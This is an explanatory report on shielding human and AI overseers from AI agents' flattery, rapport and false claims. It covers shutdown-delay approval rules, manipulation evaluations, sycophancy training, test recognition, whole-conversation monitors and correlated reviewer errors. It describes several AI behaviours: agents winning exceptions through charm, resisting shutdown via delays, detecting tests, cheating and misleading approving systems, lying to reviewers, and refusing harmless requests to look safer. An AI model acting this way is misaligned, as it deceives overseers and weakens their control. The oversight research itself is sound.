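An agent's operator usually knows the most about it and has the most reason to want it to work faster. When there is a request to widen the agent's permissions, the operator could supply the facts and leave the decision to someone outside the project. That person would look at the logs and test results before reading any argument from the agent, and would confirm important claims through a separate channel.

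A newcomer needs time to understand a billing system and may refuse sensible requests out of caution. If customers are waiting for a fix, even an hour's delay can be expensive. The company could reduce the delay by naming a few outside reviewers in advance and paying them to keep up with the system. The reviewers would gradually get to know the agent too, so the company would have to replace them from time to time.

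A wider permission could also expire after, say, 30 days. Revoking the permission of an agent that has done nothing wrong feels like an accusation, and a busy team may never do it. If the permission expires, nobody has to revoke it, and whoever considers renewing it can check how the agent has used it. The loan officers became more accurate when they expected a successor to examine their work, and regular review by someone new might make operators more accurate too.

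### Postponing a shutdown

Requiring two signatures to delay a shutdown protects better against improper delays than requiring two signatures to carry it out. Suppose again that each of two people gives way with probability 0.2 when an agent or its users ask for a delay. If both must approve the delay, it happens 4% of the time when they decide independently and 12% when their decisions have a correlation of 0.5. If both must approve the shutdown, either person can stop it by giving way, so an improper delay happens 36% of the time when they decide independently and 28% when their decisions are correlated.

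A rule meant to prevent hasty shutdowns could make it easier to talk people out of necessary ones. To guard against improper delays, any one authorised person should be able to stop the system, and keeping it running past the planned time should require two. The company could set written criteria beforehand for which reasons justify a delay, such as an unfinished transfer of patient records, and how long the delay may last. The company would then check any reason given without relying on the system. It would help to set the criteria before millions of users become attached to a model, as happened with GPT-4o.

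This arrangement would produce more unnecessary shutdowns. If each of the two people wrongly wants to stop the system 5% of the time when it should keep running, and they decide independently, at least one of them will do so about 10% of the time. That may matter little for a coding agent that can resume work the next morning. A hospital would need staff ready to schedule operations by hand before it gave any one person the power to stop its scheduling system.

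## Can changes to the model or automated checks reduce the risk?

Procedures such as outside review make an agent's charm matter less, but they take up people's time. A developer could also test a model for manipulation before release and train it to flatter and deceive less. A company that uses the model could have another AI system read the model's conversations or check its requests. Developers and researchers have tried all of these measures, though seldom to protect overseers.

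### How developers test for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a Google DeepMind study of how often its model Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their views. The study involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model. They could then act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus. Some talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others to a version with the same goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

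A language model counted attempts at manipulation by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version that only had the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards. People were also less likely to move towards the persuading model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because it used those tactics most on people who were already resisting.

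Counting tactics therefore can't replace testing a model on people. But the measure of success also has a weakness, because it counts everyone who was swayed, including those swayed by a good argument.

The main problem for overseers is that the eight tactics don't include flattery or building rapport, so an agent that won its operator over with thanks and small favours would score zero for manipulation attempts. The results also varied by subject, and the model was least effective on health, so a low score on health is weak evidence about code approvals. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind plans to study how a model's agentic abilities affect manipulation, which would bring the tests closer to an overseer's situation.

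Other tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models to argue for harmful causes such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This test is useful for preventing misuse, but it measures whether a model obeys a harmful order, and a billing agent that charms its operator would be doing so without being ordered to.

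### What company policies and EU rules cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the dangerous abilities the company watches for and what it does when a model has them. It treats manipulation as a form of misuse. A model reaches the threshold for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be a likely result. The company calls this threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.

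A different part of the framework, on misalignment, would cover an agent that got around its own overseers. In that part, Google DeepMind watches for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. For such models, it periodically assesses the risk and may add safeguards, such as monitoring their written reasoning.

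Neither the misuse rules nor the misalignment rules fit rapport with an overseer well. One skipped review is not severe harm, and the misalignment threshold doesn't mention persuading people, although its wording could include that. The misuse rules require safeguards against manipulation only before a model is released outside the company. Staff who test and run unreleased models are overseers too, but they are protected by the misalignment rules instead, which cover high-risk internal use.

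In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its main safety policy and said it would address it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic left persuasion out when it revised its own safety policy in October 2024 because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Companies revise these policies often, so both decisions are better evidence of the companies' reasoning at the time than of their current rules.

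The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the code and the EU's AI Act both define it mainly by its results, and the Act bans manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's researchers argue for counting attempts as well, partly because testers can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its later effects. This broader definition is more useful to overseers, because an agent might use flattery to get 20 harmless changes past review before a harmful one, and a rule based on results would cover only the last.

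### Training models to flatter and deceive less

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on small open models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, trying each for about half an hour on one chip and comparing results. On each test, their score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

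share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model stands by the truth 60% of the time when a user disagrees, and training raises this to 80%, training has closed a 50% share of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares on three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve the result on even one test scored zero.

The best method for reducing sycophancy altered the small model's internal activity to make it less agreeable, then trained the original model to match the altered one. The best method for reducing deception used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't do well by contradicting everything.

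The method for deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement, but the one for sycophancy achieved only 26%. The sycophancy method worked much better on a test of models' feedback (68%) than on a test of whether they side with people who describe a personal conflict (33%). Chen and colleagues also ran a further test for each behaviour that the agents had never seen, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten.

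The results were weaker in open-ended audits, where another model invents a scenario, talks to the trained model and scores its worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. In three-turn audits, the winning method for deception lowered the average score from 7.5 to 5.7, just over a quarter of the possible improvement. Scoring only the worst behaviour is a harsh standard, which may partly explain the weaker results. But a method from the middle of the rankings did about equally well in the audits, so the winner's extra points may reflect little real improvement. One unusual method for sycophancy outscored the normal ones on the tests but did barely better in the audits than no training.

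Training also seemed to make the small models worse at following instructions. Their scores on a standard test of this fell for all ten behaviours. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but drops in all ten probably aren't. An operator may not want a more honest agent if it follows fewer of her instructions.

Agents also used the approach on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Training them to improve on ten problems at once lowered their average audit scores from 6.2 to 4.9 and from 6.5 to 4.3, respectively. However, a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. Of the 73 versions of the smaller model that the researchers rejected, 69 had become too unwilling to help with harmless requests.

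Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in such training sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. No one has tested whether a less sycophantic model wins fewer concessions from a person who has worked with it for weeks.

### Has the model changed, or has it recognised the test?

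Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users in 40% of test conversations before training and 10% afterwards. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise three-quarters of the tests and stop wrongly agreeing in those, while behaving as before everywhere else. In the second case, the measured rate would also be 10% (0.25 × 40%), but the rate in real use would still be 40%.

The experiments on small models didn't include a check for whether the models recognised that they were being tested. This is a less likely explanation for the results there than in stronger models, and the unseen tests make it harder for a model to pass by learning the style of one test. In the experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training that made a model more likely to say it was in a test. A model that recognised the test without saying so would still pass this check.

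Newer Claude models behaved much better in replays of the 2026 incident with the software maintainer, but they also suggested more often that they might be in a test. Developers now report on this problem. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

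A developer could make the test scenarios gradually more realistic and see whether the improvement shrinks. If it does, the model was probably responding to signs of a test. Records of ordinary work would be better, because they contain no staged scenario to recognise. The developer could collect cases in which an operator made a claim that later proved wrong, such as that a fix was safe, and compare how often the old and new models had agreed with it. There would be few such cases, and they would leave out mistakes that nobody discovered.

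### Reviewing whole conversations

Content filters missed the friendly stages of a simulated romance scam because each message looked harmless by itself. A reviewer that scores an AI agent's messages one at a time would miss any sign of a problem for the same reason, since the sign would be in how the messages relate to each other and to the agent's requests.

A reviewer that reads six weeks of messages together could check whether the exceptions an agent requests keep getting bigger, whether the second engineer is always away on Fridays, or whether the agent has told two people different stories. It could also compare the agent's warmth just before a request with its warmth at other times.

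Suppose the reviewer rates the warmth of each message from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and messages that come just before a request for an exception are 1 point warmer on average. Nobody could notice this in a single message. But if there are 20 such messages and 500 others, the standard error of the difference is

√(2² ÷ 20 + 2² ÷ 500) ≈ 0.46

The gap of 1 point is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, which would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A company with 1,000 agents would still get about 30 false alarms. The developer could detect smaller gaps by combining the records of many operators who use the same model. With 100 times as many messages, it could detect a gap of 0.1 points with the same confidence, but it would learn only about the model's habits, not whether any one operator had given way.

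Long records are hard for AI systems to read too. When Chen and colleagues checked whether their AI researchers had cheated, the records were too long for a model to read at once, so their monitor worked through each one in stages. That process could miss small signs that are weeks apart. An operator may also object to her company reading all her conversations with her agent, particularly if the results could affect her job.

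### Rapport between AI systems

An AI reviewer might also be easier to persuade after a friendly conversation. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. In one version, the two copies chatted for three rounds before one challenged the other's answer to a contentious question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere.

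The models changed their answers more often when the challenge followed the chat than when there was no earlier conversation, even though the arguments were the same. Other ways of creating trust, such as telling a model it had worked with its partner for a long time, had a similar effect. However, the researchers did not compare a friendly chat with a neutral one of the same length, so some of the effect may come from having talked at all. The models were also answering questions rather than approving requests, and companies now use much stronger models.

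The models' own reports of trust were a poor guide to how easily they could be persuaded. Buyl and colleagues gave them a questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, and had them play games in which they could invest money with their partner. The ways of building trust that most raised the questionnaire scores or the investments were not the ones that made models easiest to persuade, and some of the correlations were strongly negative. A company therefore can't find out by asking an AI reviewer whether it has been won over. But unlike a person, a model can be tested on the same request afresh, so the company could present the request with and without the friendly history and see whether the decision changes.

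Lies seem to be a bigger danger than warmth. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that agents instructed to influence an AI reviewer won more approvals for proposals that deserved rejection, mostly by making false claims. When agents made threats, reviewers that rejected the proposal usually mentioned the threat and said it had no bearing on their decision. A reviewer that resists open pressure may therefore still be deceived by false claims. Persistence may explain part of the increase in approvals, since these agents could keep trying after a refusal, whereas comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

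The reviewer's place in a hierarchy may also matter. Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that AI agents with lower status in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. This is a reason not to describe a reviewer as an assistant to the agent it checks.

### Is an AI reviewer better than a person?

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. Human testers in Claude Code refused a dangerous command less often as a session went on, but an AI reviewer can start afresh for each request. With no memory of the agent, it would not build up goodwill toward it over six weeks of work. It can also read the complete logs, and a company can replace it in a day if it proves unreliable.

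But forgetting also removes the wariness a person would feel when a suspicious request they had refused comes back, so the agent could keep asking fresh copies of the reviewer until one says yes. To prevent this, the company could show each copy the earlier refusals without the friendly conversation around them.

Shared weaknesses are harder to fix. As with two human reviewers, an AI reviewer adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the human reviewer. If the human approves 20% of improper requests and the AI approves 10%, then 2% get past both when their errors are independent, but about 8% do when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Plausible lies that neither can check would produce this kind of correlation.

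An agent and a reviewer built on the same model may find the same bad arguments convincing, so their mistakes are probably more correlated than those of different models. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to act as the AI researchers and to confirm suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, including eight in which a researcher had tried to mislead the AI system that approved its proposals. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the researchers, the true number is higher by an unknown amount. A reviewer from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots, but still some, because models learn from much of the same text.

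This problem is worse when many companies use the same AI reviewer, because a story that fools one copy will probably fool them all, whereas another engineer may catch what a tired colleague missed.

A company also has to decide what the reviewer may see. Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents doesn't see the agent's explanations, but a reviewer looking for signs of rapport has to read them. It would be safer to have one system decide on requests without seeing the conversation, and a second system, with no power to approve anything, read the conversation and report to a person.

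Before relying on either, the company could plant 20 improper requests among real ones and see which of them the human and the AI reviewer approve. Suppose the human approves four, and the AI reviewer approves two of those four and no others. The reviewers probably share a weakness, since their mistakes would overlap this much by chance only about 3% of the time. The AI reviewer would then add less protection than its 10% error rate suggests, and the company would do better to have someone check the facts in such requests at their source.
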